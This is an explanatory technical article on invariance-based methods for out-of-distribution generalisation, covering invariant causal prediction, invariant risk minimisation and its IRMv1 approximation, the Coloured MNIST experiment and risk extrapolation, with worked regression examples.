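# Invariance across environments: predictors and policies that ignore nuisance factors

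## Environments, nuisance factors and what it means to generalise

Invariance across environments is a machine-learning approach to a common problem: models often do well under the conditions that produced their training data and badly under others. Training data tend to come from a few hospitals, cities, cameras or simulated buildings, and models learn whatever regularities help there, including some that don't hold elsewhere. The approach keeps the data from each source separate and looks for one rule that is the best available in all of them, on the reasoning that such a rule is less likely to depend on a regularity specific to one source. It grew out of statistical work on cause and effect. Around 2019, machine-learning researchers adapted it to image classifiers, and soon afterwards to agents that learn to act from rewards.

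The usual illustration is a thought experiment about cows and camels from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the method of that name. A classifier is trained on labelled photographs in which most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. If it labels green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", it has a low training error but fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of the cows on pasture in one and 90% in the other. In the pooled photographs, pasture is a good but imperfect sign of a cow. Keeping the two sets apart also reveals that the strength of this link depends on the country, which suggests it may differ again elsewhere. The link between a cow's shape and its label shows no such variation. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, researchers lose the information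 about these differences when they shuffle their data before training, as they routinely do.

Something close to the thought experiment happens in practice. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran a photograph of a cow on a beach through a commercial tagging service, whose top five labels included "Water" and "Seashore" but no animal. They then measured the effect using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by motion or heat, in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations mislabelled 19.06% of other pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine new ones. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate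 at the original ones. Scenery therefore cannot explain the whole gap, and Beery and colleagues list six other complications, including poor light, motion blur and animals half hidden by bushes. These figures are for an image network of that period.

### Predictors, policies and their environments

An environment is one set of conditions under which someone collects data or a policy acts. The researcher decides how finely to divide the world into environments. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) treats each camera location as a unit and keeps the test cameras out of the training set, while *WildIng* (2026) compares whole regions, the African savanna and the American Southwest. Formally, an environment $e$ is a probability distribution over pairs $(X^e, Y^e)$ of an input and a target, such as a photograph and its correct label.

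A nuisance factor is a feature that varies between environments but does not affect the right answer or the best action. A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the target that holds in some environments and weakens, vanishes or reverses in others. In recognising cows, pasture is a nuisance factor, and its association with cows is a spurious correlation.

A predictor $f$ turns an input into an answer, and a loss function $\ell$ scores how far the answer is from the truth. The average loss in an environment is the predictor's risk there:

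$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

A predictor can be split into two stages, $f = w \circ \Phi$. The representation $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, and the final rule $w$ turns those features into an answer. An ideal representation for the cow problem would keep the animal's shape and drop the landscape. An invariant predictor is, roughly, a representation for which the same final rule is best in every environment.

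An agent that acts has a policy $\pi$ in place of a predictor. The policy is a rule that assigns actions, or probabilities of actions, to what the agent observes. Its return is the total reward it collects, and $J^e(\pi)$ is its expected return in environment $e$. Environments can differ in more ways for a policy than for a classifier. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes these differences with a variable called the context, which stays constant during an episode and determines the starting situation, the consequences of actions, what the agent observes and what earns reward. Only the set of possible actions is the same in every environment. For example, repainting a door changes only what the agent observes, while stiffening its hinge changes the effect of a push.

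### The worst case as the aim

Let $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ be the set of all environments that matter, including many that nobody has observed, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ the few that supply training data. Arjovsky and colleagues define the aim as a predictor with the lowest possible value of

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

where OOD abbreviates "out of distribution". Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, set the matching aim for policies, which is to maximise the lowest expected return, $\min_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} J^e(\pi)$. (They say "domain" for environment.)

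One could average over environments instead of taking the maximum, weighting each by how likely it is. In the doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2021) objects that people can seldom write down these probabilities, and that the calculation is often intractable even when they can. Arjovsky also concedes that the worst case has a weakness. Some environments are harder or noisier than others, and two predictors that do equally well in the hardest one get the same score even if one of them is clearly worse in an easy one. Kirk and colleagues use an average, the expected return over the test environments. The choice matters because a policy that works in ninety-nine buildings and does serious damage in the hundredth may have an excellent average return despite a terrible minimum.

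Neither aim is well defined until we specify what $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains. No method can succeed if a future environment may be unrelated to the training ones, and Kirk and colleagues add that improving generalisation in some settings can worsen it in others.

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average error on the pooled data of all training environments. If training and future environments are random draws from one population, only average error matters, and nothing else is known about the problem, then ERM is, as Arjovsky writes, essentially the best one can do. Those conditions fail when the training data come from two or three environments chosen for convenience and the predictor must be safe in very different ones. The ERM objective also does not reward stability across environments. Given equal numbers of cows from the two countries,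 training pools links of 80% and 90% into a single link of 85%.

A natural remedy, minimising the highest risk among the training environments, only rebalances those environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution is a stationary point of some weighted sum of the training risks. It therefore gives no protection against a correlation that is strong in all the training environments but reverses elsewhere.

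### Causes, effects and interventions

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Three nodes are enough to show where ERM goes wrong:

$$X_1 \longrightarrow Y \longrightarrow X_2$$

The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$, its cause, and $X_2$, its effect. Arjovsky attaches an equation to each variable:

$$X_1 := \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 := \beta_e Y + \varepsilon_2$$

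Each $\varepsilon$ is independent random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The equations run from left to right, like lines of code. An intervention changes one or more of them to produce a new environment. In this example the environments differ only in $\beta_e$. It is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, and it can take any value across the environments in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$.

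In both training environments $X_2$ is a magnified copy of $Y$ with hardly any noise, so a method that minimises error will use it. The least-squares fit to equal amounts of data from the two is about $0.18X_1 + 0.05X_2$, with a mean squared error of 0.18. Predicting $Y$ by $X_1$ alone gives a much higher training error of 1. If $\beta_e$ is −200, however, the error of the pooled rule rises to about 277, and it grows without limit as $\beta_e$ moves further from zero, while the error of the $X_1$ rule stays at 1. Every linear rule that gives $X_2$ any weight has unlimited worst-case risk. Among the linear rules that ignore $X_2$, predicting $Y$ by $X_1$ itself has the lowest worst-case risk.

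The $X_1$ rule is stable because the equation for $Y$ contains only the direct causes of $Y$ and some noise. An intervention that changes only other equations leaves this one intact, and once the direct causes are known, only the noise is uncertain. The distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes therefore stays the same. Predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ means inverting the last equation, so the prediction rule has to change whenever $\beta_e$ does. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses the invariance to search for causes. Its method collects every set of variables given which the target has the same distribution in all environments, and with high probability the set of direct causes is among them.

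The guarantee no longer holds if someone intervenes on the target itself, and it can fail if a hidden variable influences both the target and its causes. It can also fail if the set leaves out a direct cause or replaces it with an indirect one. For example, rain affects a harvest through soil moisture. On irrigated farms, rainfall predicts the harvest less well than it does elsewhere, but soil moisture predicts it just as well.

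Photographs fit this scheme awkwardly, since no single pixel causes anybody to write "cow". Any causal story would concern features like shape, which a representation first has to extract from the pixels. The cows also differ from the three-variable example in what ERM would learn from unlimited data. In the example ERM still goes wrong, because the effect is the better predictor in training. In the photographs, a cow's shape goes with the label every time and pasture only 80% or 90% of the time. Arjovsky notes that ERM would therefore end up with shape, given unlimited data, a flexible enough model and environments that share the same range of images. Real classifiers lack at least one of these. Arjovsky's explanation for why they rely on grass, which the thesis presents as a belief and not a measured result, is that large networks can fit a finite training set perfectly in many ways, training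 tends towards a simple one, and grass texture is simpler to detect than the outline of an animal. A bigger dataset is therefore an alternative to invariance for photographs, but in the three-variable example more data helps only if it brings in new values of $\beta_e$.

### Three kinds of shift

People use "distribution shift" for almost any difference between training and deployment. Invariance is a remedy for only some of these differences.

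It is best suited to cases where only nuisance factors change. Cows may appear on beaches, or $\beta_e$ may take a new value, but the relation between the direct causes and the target stays the same. If the training environments differ enough to expose the unstable correlations, a method can discard those correlations and keep the stable ones. The same reasoning applies to policies. Sonar and colleagues treat reward as the target variable, with the action and a few relevant features of the situation as its direct causes. In their test task, a robot has to fetch a key, and the key's colour is not one of those features.

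If the link between causes and target changes, a rule that was optimal in every earlier environment can become wrong. Suppose the annotators in a third country also label water buffalo as cows. The same shape now requires a different label. Arjovsky and colleagues exclude such cases by defining $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ to include only interventions that leave the average of $Y$ given its direct causes unchanged, though the noise around that average may vary within limits. If the link already differs among the training environments, comparing them can reveal that no stable rule exists for those features, but the training data cannot reveal a change that occurs only after deployment.

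Invariance partly helps with inputs unlike any in training. If only a nuisance factor is new, such as a grey key after training with red and green ones, a representation that ignores colour altogether still works. But training with red and green keys only constrains how a network treats red and green, and whether it also ignores grey depends on the network. New values of the relevant features are a harder problem, because the best answer for given features is defined only where those features occur. Arjovsky observes that extending the relation between features and answers to new features requires an assumption about its form, for example that it is linear. Distance from the training data also matters. Kirk and colleagues distinguish new values inside the training range, new combinations of familiar values, and values outside the range altogether. A robot that has handled light boxes on rough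 floors and heavy boxes on smooth ones meets a new combination when a heavy box stands on a rough floor.

### Zero-shot generalisation and adaptation

All of this concerns zero-shot generalisation, where the predictor or policy is used in a new environment without further training or any data from it. Procgen, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels, is a typical test. A policy is trained on 200 fixed levels of a game and tested on the full range of levels. Methods that adapt after deployment relax this restriction. Some retrain on labelled examples from the new environment, and others use its unlabelled inputs, although Beery and colleagues tried one of the unlabelled methods on their camera traps and saw no improvement.

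The border is less sharp for policies with memory. A robot can detect in its first few steps that the floor is slippery and then walk more carefully. Kirk and colleagues still count this as zero-shot, as long as the adjustment happens within a single episode and the policy stays the same. The same policy can behave differently in different environments because its input is the history of observations.

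Kirk and colleagues give two reasons for the strict setting. First, learning during deployment is often too slow or too dangerous, and even a system that will keep learning has to perform acceptably when it is first deployed. Second, audits and formal verification are expensive and would have to be repeated after every update. They accept that real projects can often relax the restriction. The case for invariance is weaker where adaptation is easy and safe, because ignoring unstable features increases training error, from 0.18 to 1 in the three-variable example. A system that can check locally whether pasture still goes with cows has less reason to accept that increase.

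## Invariant risk minimisation

Peters and colleagues search for causes with a method called invariant causal prediction (ICP). Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps ICP's central idea but trains a representation instead of searching through sets of inputs, so it can be used on images.

### Invariant causal prediction

Given $p$ candidate variables and data from several environments, ICP tests every subset $S$ of the variables, including the empty one. The hypothesis is that a single linear rule based on $S$ holds in every environment, with errors that are independent of the variables in $S$ and have the same distribution everywhere. Peters and colleagues propose two tests. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. ICP discards every subset that fails and returns $\hat S$, the set of variables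 common to all the surviving subsets.

Suppose the test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, and let $S^*$ be the set of direct causes. Then $S^*$ survives with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever it does, the overlap of the survivors cannot contain anything outside it:

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This protects against identifying false causes, but ICP can still miss real ones. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset normally passes the invariance test and ICP identifies no causes. Adding environments can enlarge the set of causes that are identifiable in principle, and never shrinks it.

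Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout data. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in cells where researchers had knocked out another gene than in untouched cells, so the empty subset fails. No significant difference remains given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, so the subset containing only that gene passes. The analysis requires knowing only which condition each data point came from, not which variables each knockout affected.

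The obvious drawback is the amount of computation, because there are $2^p$ subsets. That is more than a billion for thirty variables, and a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the subsets, or first using an ordinary regression to screen out irrelevant variables. These shortcuts help with genes but not with photographs. As Arjovsky points out, the same pixel may show a cow's ear in one picture and sky in the next, so no fixed subset of pixels has a stable relation to the label.

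Arjovsky also objects to the use of hypothesis tests. If an invariance holds only approximately, with enough data the tests reject every subset and ICP reports that nothing is a cause. That may be correct, but it leaves the user without a predictor, even when one of the rejected subsets would have worked almost perfectly in every environment.

### Three regressions

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce IRM with a small example in which even ICP's notion of invariance is too strict. It has the same causal chain as before, from $X_1$ to $Y$ to $X_2$, but what changes between environments is the amount of noise:

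$$X_1 := \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + \varepsilon_2$$

The noise terms are independent with mean 0. Both $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ have variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, while $\varepsilon_2$ always has variance 1. The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment produced by replacing the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$, for instance with $X_2 := 10^6$, or by varying the noise in $Y$ within a finite range.

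There are three ways to predict $Y$ by least squares from at least one input. With one input and means of zero, the best coefficient is the covariance of the input with $Y$ divided by the variance of the input. For $X_1$ both quantities equal $\sigma^2$, so the coefficient is 1 whatever the noise. For $X_2$ the covariance is the variance of $Y$, which is $2\sigma^2$, and the variance of $X_2$ is $2\sigma^2 + 1$. The coefficient is therefore

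$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2+1}$$

and it changes with $\sigma^2$.

With both inputs, the difference $X_2 - X_1 = \varepsilon_Y + \varepsilon_2$ carries information about the noise in $Y$. The best estimate of $\varepsilon_Y$ from this difference multiplies it by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. Adding that estimate to $X_1$ gives

$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}X_2$$

| Inputs | Coefficients at $\sigma^2=10$ | Coefficients at $\sigma^2=20$ | Mean squared errors |
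|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ | 20/21 | 40/41 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments, but it is by far the least accurate of the three in training. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives $\tfrac{1}{16}X_1 + \tfrac{15}{16}X_2$, with a mean squared error of 0.94. In the environment where $X_2$ is always a million, the predictions of this rule are off by more than 900,000, while the error of the $X_1$ rule depends only on the noise in $Y$.

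ICP cannot find the $X_1$ rule either. The rule's errors have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the test rejects the subset containing only $X_1$. With unlimited data it rejects the other subsets too. But the regressions that include $X_2$ have nearly equal error variances in the two environments, so with only a few hundred observations per environment, those subsets would probably pass, and ICP would identify $X_2$ as a cause of $Y$ when it is an effect. Peters and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that the noise in the target has the same distribution in every environment.

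### The definition and the optimisation problem

IRM requires the best rule to be the same in every environment and allows its errors to vary. In the definition of Arjovsky and colleagues, a representation $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor $w \circ \Phi$ across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ if a single final rule $w$ is optimal in all of them at once:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

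For the two most common loss functions, squared error and cross-entropy, the best final rule returns the average of $Y$ given the features. (Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers and is high when a model assigns a low probability to the correct label.) The definition then amounts to a condition on conditional expectations. For every feature value $h$ that occurs in both environments $e$ and $e'$,

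$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

If the target is a yes-or-no label, this expectation is the probability of "yes". The proportion of cows among pictures that the representation maps to $h$ must be the same in both countries, though $h$ may occur more often in one than in the other. In the regression example, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1 = x] = x$ in both environments, so $X_1$ meets the condition even though its variance doubles.

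Invariance alone is not enough, because a representation can achieve it by discarding everything. Without any features, the best prediction of $Y$ in the example is 0 in both environments, which is perfectly stable and useless. IRM therefore looks for the most accurate of the invariant predictors:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

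Predicting by $X_1$ has a total risk of 10 + 20 = 30, and always predicting 0 has a total risk of 60, so IRM selects $X_1$ over 0. The pooled rule has a total risk below 2, but the constraint excludes it.

This is a two-level optimisation problem in which the outer level searches for a representation and a final rule, and each constraint contains its own minimisation. When $\Phi$ is a neural network, checking the constraints after every small change would mean finding the best final rule again in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the problem with an approximation, IRMv1, which can be optimised with ordinary gradient descent. Seven years later, IRMv1 is still the version people typically use, according to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classifiers.

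### From IRM to IRMv1

The approximation begins by turning the constraints into a penalty. The new objective is

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big( R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w,\Phi,e) \Big)$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and the number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ERM. What remains is to choose $\mathbb{D}$.

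Suppose $w$ is linear and the loss is squared error. The best final rule for environment $e$ then has an explicit formula,

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big]$$

and the natural penalty is the squared distance $\|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$. It behaves badly, as the regression example shows. Take the representation $\Phi(x) = (x_1, c\,x_2)$, where $c$ controls how much of $X_2$ gets through, and hold $w$ at $(1, 0)$. The invariant solution is $c = 0$. For any other value of $c$, the best final rule simply undoes the scaling: it divides the ideal weight on $X_2$ by $c$. The squared distance works out as

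$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\right)^2\left(1+\frac{1}{c^2}\right)$$

As $c$ approaches 0, this distance grows without limit, but at $c = 0$ the second feature vanishes, $w$ is optimal and the distance can be taken as zero. The right answer is therefore an isolated point surrounded by arbitrarily large values, and gradient descent moves away from it, towards larger $c$. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the penalty also tends to zero as $c$ grows. With these equations it instead levels off at about 0.83 in one environment and 0.91 in the other, but gradient descent still moves in the wrong direction.

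The trouble comes from the matrix inverse. Multiplying through by the matrix removes it and leaves the penalty

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w,\Phi,e) = \Big\| \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\big]w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\big] \Big\|^2$$

which is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal. In the example it equals $\sigma^4c^2$, or $100c^2$ and $400c^2$ in the two environments. Both are smooth parabolas with their lowest point at $c = 0$. Up to a constant factor, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ is the squared gradient of the risk with respect to $w$. It therefore measures the slope of the risk at the current final rule, whereas the first penalty measured the distance to the lowest point.

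This lets training drive the penalty towards zero without making the predictor any more invariant. If we multiply all the features by 0.001 and all the weights in $w$ by 1,000, every prediction stays the same, but $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ shrinks by a factor of a million. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing $w$ in advance. They argue that this loses no generality, because any invertible transformation can be moved between $\Phi$ and $w$. Training then searches for a representation on which the fixed $w$ is optimal in every environment.

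If any nonzero $w$ will do, then so will $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, which ignores every feature except the first. It seems odd that a single number could be enough, and Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem for linear predictors to show that it is. Let $v$ be the vector of weights that a linear predictor puts on the raw inputs, and let each $R^e$ be convex and differentiable. Then $v$ is an invariant predictor, for some linear representation with a final rule that is optimal in all environments, if and only if

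$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when all the weights in $v$ grow by the same proportion. A linear predictor is therefore invariant exactly when scaling its outputs up or down would not lower the risk in any environment. If $w$ is optimal on top of $\Phi$, the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$, which is $\Phi\nabla R^e(v)$, must be zero. Since $v = \Phi^\top w$, we have $v^\top\nabla R^e(v) = w^\top\Phi\nabla R^e(v) = 0$. For the converse, one can choose a representation that discards all the directions in which the gradients point. This representation keeps $v$, because the condition makes $v$ perpendicular to all the gradients.

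Applied to the regression example, the theorem singles out the right rule. For a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ the condition becomes

$$\sigma^2\big[(a+b)(1-a-b) + b(1-b)\big] = b^2$$

and it has to hold for $\sigma^2 = 10$ and for $\sigma^2 = 20$. The bracket does not depend on $\sigma^2$, so both equations can hold only if the bracket and $b$ are zero. That leaves $a = 0$ or $a = 1$. The only invariant linear predictors are the useless one that always predicts 0 and the causal one that predicts $Y$ by $X_1$, and the second has the lower risk.

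Since one output is enough, $\Phi$ can be the entire predictor, and $w$ shrinks to a dummy multiplier with the value 1. The gradient form of the penalty also makes sense for losses other than squared error. The result is IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big)$$

Training never changes $w$, which is included only so that the loss can be differentiated with respect to it. For a predictor with a single output $o$, *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) writes the condition for a zero penalty as $\mathbb{E}_e[o \cdot \partial\ell/\partial o] = 0$ in each environment. A classifier's outputs are usually log-odds, and multiplying them by a number greater than 1 makes every prediction more confident. The penalty is therefore positive when the classifier is overconfident or underconfident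 overall in any environment. Squaring each environment's gradient prevents overconfidence in one environment from cancelling underconfidence in another.

Each training step estimates the gradient from small random batches of examples, and the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by estimating the gradient on two separate batches from the same environment and multiplying the two estimates.

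### What the approximation gives up

The first loss comes from using a penalty instead of a constraint. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the solutions approach those of the original problem with a linear final rule, but any finite $\lambda$ allows some invariance to be traded for lower training error. In the regression example, each environment's condition describes an ellipse in the plane of $a$ and $b$, and the two ellipses touch at the causal solution without crossing. Nearby points along them nearly satisfy both conditions, so they incur only a tiny penalty. With $\lambda$ at 10,000 the best rule is roughly $0.98X_1 + 0.12X_2$, and raising $\lambda$ to a million still leaves a weight of about 0.03 on $X_2$. Such a small weight is much better than ERM's 15/16 if $X_2$ stays within reasonable bounds, but it does not protect against the worst case, because $X_2$ can take any value in $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$.

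The objective is also no longer convex, even for linear predictors, so the result can depend on where training starts. The predictor that always returns 0 has zero penalty for any $\lambda$, so only the risk term adds to its objective value.

More seriously, the penalty checks invariance only against linear final rules. Suppose the label is "yes" for 60% of the examples in one environment and 70% in another, and a classifier outputs log-odds of 0 for all of them. Its features carry no information, so the best constant prediction differs between the environments and the predictor is not invariant under the full definition. But multiplying 0 by anything gives 0, so the penalty is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues noticed this and expected the risk term to eliminate such predictors, but they left open whether some non-invariant predictors could pass both terms. The penalty depends on an average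 over all outputs, so it can also be zero for a classifier that is too confident about some pictures and too hesitant about others. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the gap between IRMv1 and the full definition can make IRMv1 miss the intended invariance even in simple problems. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) derives conditions under which the IRM objective itself fails.

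A more flexible final rule does not easily fix this either. A zero gradient shows that $w$ is optimal only if the risk is convex in $w$, as it is for linear rules with squared error or cross-entropy. The risk is generally not convex when the final rule is a neural network, and Arjovsky notes that the gradient could then vanish at a saddle point, where $w$ is not optimal. The thesis calls the design of penalties for nonlinear final rules a completely open problem.

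### The first experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on larger versions of the regression example, with three training environments and ten numbers each in place of $X_1$ and $X_2$. They tested all eight combinations of three choices: whether a hidden variable influenced the inputs and the target, whether the inputs were scrambled mixtures of causes and effects, so that no single input was a cause, and whether the changing noise affected $Y$ or $X_2$. In all eight, IRMv1 came closest to the true weights, with errors usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP mostly identified no causes, so its errors were small on the effects, whose true weights were zero, and large on the causes.

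The better-known experiment is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed so that ERM would fail. MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and then flipped a random 25% of the labels. Someone who read every digit perfectly would therefore predict the noisy label correctly 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the noisy label in 80% of cases in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment.

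The design depends on the label noise, which makes colour a better predictor than shape in both training environments, just as $X_2$ is the better predictor in the regression example. More data of the same kind would therefore not make ERM rely on shape. If the labels had no noise, shape would predict them perfectly and ERM could in principle learn to rely on it, as with the cows.

IRMv1 can distinguish the two features by their penalties. Consider a classifier that uses only colour and is always 85% confident, which is the best confidence level for the pooled data. It is too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second, so the derivatives with respect to the dummy multiplier are about +0.087 and −0.087. These cancel in the pooled data, so ERM would leave the classifier unchanged, but their squares add up to a penalty of 0.015. A classifier that uses only the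 digit and is always 75% confident has the right confidence in both environments, so its penalty is zero. Its total cross-entropy is higher, at 1.12 against 0.85, so it has the lower IRMv1 objective only if $\lambda$ is above about 19.

The calculation also shows that IRM relies on the assumption that spurious correlations vary between the training environments. If colour had agreed with the label in 85% of cases in both environments, both derivatives would have been zero, and the colour classifier would have had the lower objective value at every $\lambda$. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* calls this assumption crucial to the method's success.

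The accuracies below are averages over ten training runs. The greyscale model is an ordinary ERM network that received the images without colour.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

ERM's test accuracy is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the network relied mostly on colour. Its training accuracy is slightly above the 85% expected from a classifier that identifies both colour and digit perfectly, so it had probably memorised some of the noisy labels too. IRM's accuracy was almost 17 percentage points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher in the test environment.

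Arjovsky and colleagues describe the greyscale model as only slightly better than IRM. But it is six points more accurate in the test environment, and IRM's accuracy falls by four points from training to test, which suggests that IRM still relied partly on colour. Their plots of the probability of label 1 at each level of the network's output support this. The curves for the different environments lie closer together for IRM than for ERM, but they separate at the extremes, where the network is most confident. The suggested explanation is that few images have such extreme outputs, so the differences there are hard to estimate and therefore hard to remove.

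These 2019 results show that the penalty can steer a neural network away from a feature that ERM would use, on a task with two colours, one spurious feature and a known difference between the training environments. Later results on data not built for this purpose have been less encouraging. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models on data from mixed sources, cites a case study on natural-language inference in which IRM improved little on ERM.

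## Other invariance criteria and how they differ

IRM holds the best final rule constant across environments. Its rivals hold other quantities constant, and the choice matters even in the small regression example, where $X_1$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X_2$, and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ in $X_1$ and $Y$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Most of the rivals miss the right rule there, which is to predict $Y$ by $X_1$. To see why, it helps to have the mean squared error of a linear rule $aX_1 + bX_2$:

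$$R = \sigma^2\big[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\big] + b^2$$

### Equal risks

Risk extrapolation (REx) looks for a predictor with the same risk in every training environment. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, recommend a version called V-REx, which penalises the variance of the risks:

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(\{R^e(f)\}_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\big)$$

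With $\beta = 0$ this is ERM. As $\beta$ grows, the risks have to become equal, even if that makes the predictor worse in the environments where it does best. The reasoning is that a risk that stays the same across the training environments should also change little when the differences between them become larger.

This works in Coloured MNIST. The digit-only classifier, always 75% confident, has a cross-entropy of 0.56 in both training environments, while the colour-only classifier, always 85% confident, has 0.51 in one and 0.34 in the other. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 37, the variance penalty outweighs the colour classifier's lower total cross-entropy. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test environment and IRM 66.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs of IRM.

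In the regression example, the same penalty favours the wrong feature, $X_2$. The $X_1$ rule has errors of 10 and 20 in the two environments, so the variance of its risks is 25. By the formula above, the two risks are equal only if the bracket is zero, which requires $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The only linear rule with equal risks therefore predicts $Y$ by $X_2$, with an error of 1 in both environments. ERM already gives $X_2$ a weight of 15/16, and V-REx raises it towards 1. We cannot tell from the risks alone whether a predictor does badly in an environment because it uses the wrong features or because the environment is noisier. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their simulations REx did poorly where the noise in the target varied between environments.

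They also prove that equal risks can identify the direct causes in a linear system. The proof assumes that the inputs include all the causes, that the noise in $Y$ never changes, and that interventions set each input to at least three different values. The earlier example with $X_2 := \beta_e Y + \varepsilon_2$ and constant noise shows why two values are not enough. The error of any rule that uses $X_2$ is a quadratic function of $\beta_e$, so it can be equal at two values of $\beta_e$ but not at three. With only the values 10 and 20, the rule $0.2X_1 + 0.06X_2$ has an error of 0.20 in both environments, far below the error of 1 for the $X_1$ rule, and V-REx would choose something close to it. With a third value of $\beta_e$, the rule's errors would no longer all be equal.

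Equal risks are the better criterion when environments differ in how often each kind of input occurs and the predictor cannot do well on every kind. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, inputs are either high-stakes or low-stakes, and a model with no other information has to guess which. Suppose, for illustration, that mistaking a high-stakes input for a low-stakes one loses 4 points, that the opposite mistake loses 1, and that high-stakes inputs make up 5% of one training environment and 10% of the other. Always guessing "low-stakes" loses 0.2 and 0.4 points on average. No other strategy does better in either environment, so ERM, worst-case training and IRM all produce this one. But it loses 4 points every time in an environment where all inputs are high-stakes. Guessing "high-stakes" 80% of the time loses 0.8 points on average whatever the mix. It is the only strategy with equal risks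 in the two training environments, and it has the lowest worst-case loss across all possible mixes. Whether that is worth the extra loss in training depends on whether high-stakes inputs might ever exceed 20%, because above that level always guessing "low-stakes" loses more.

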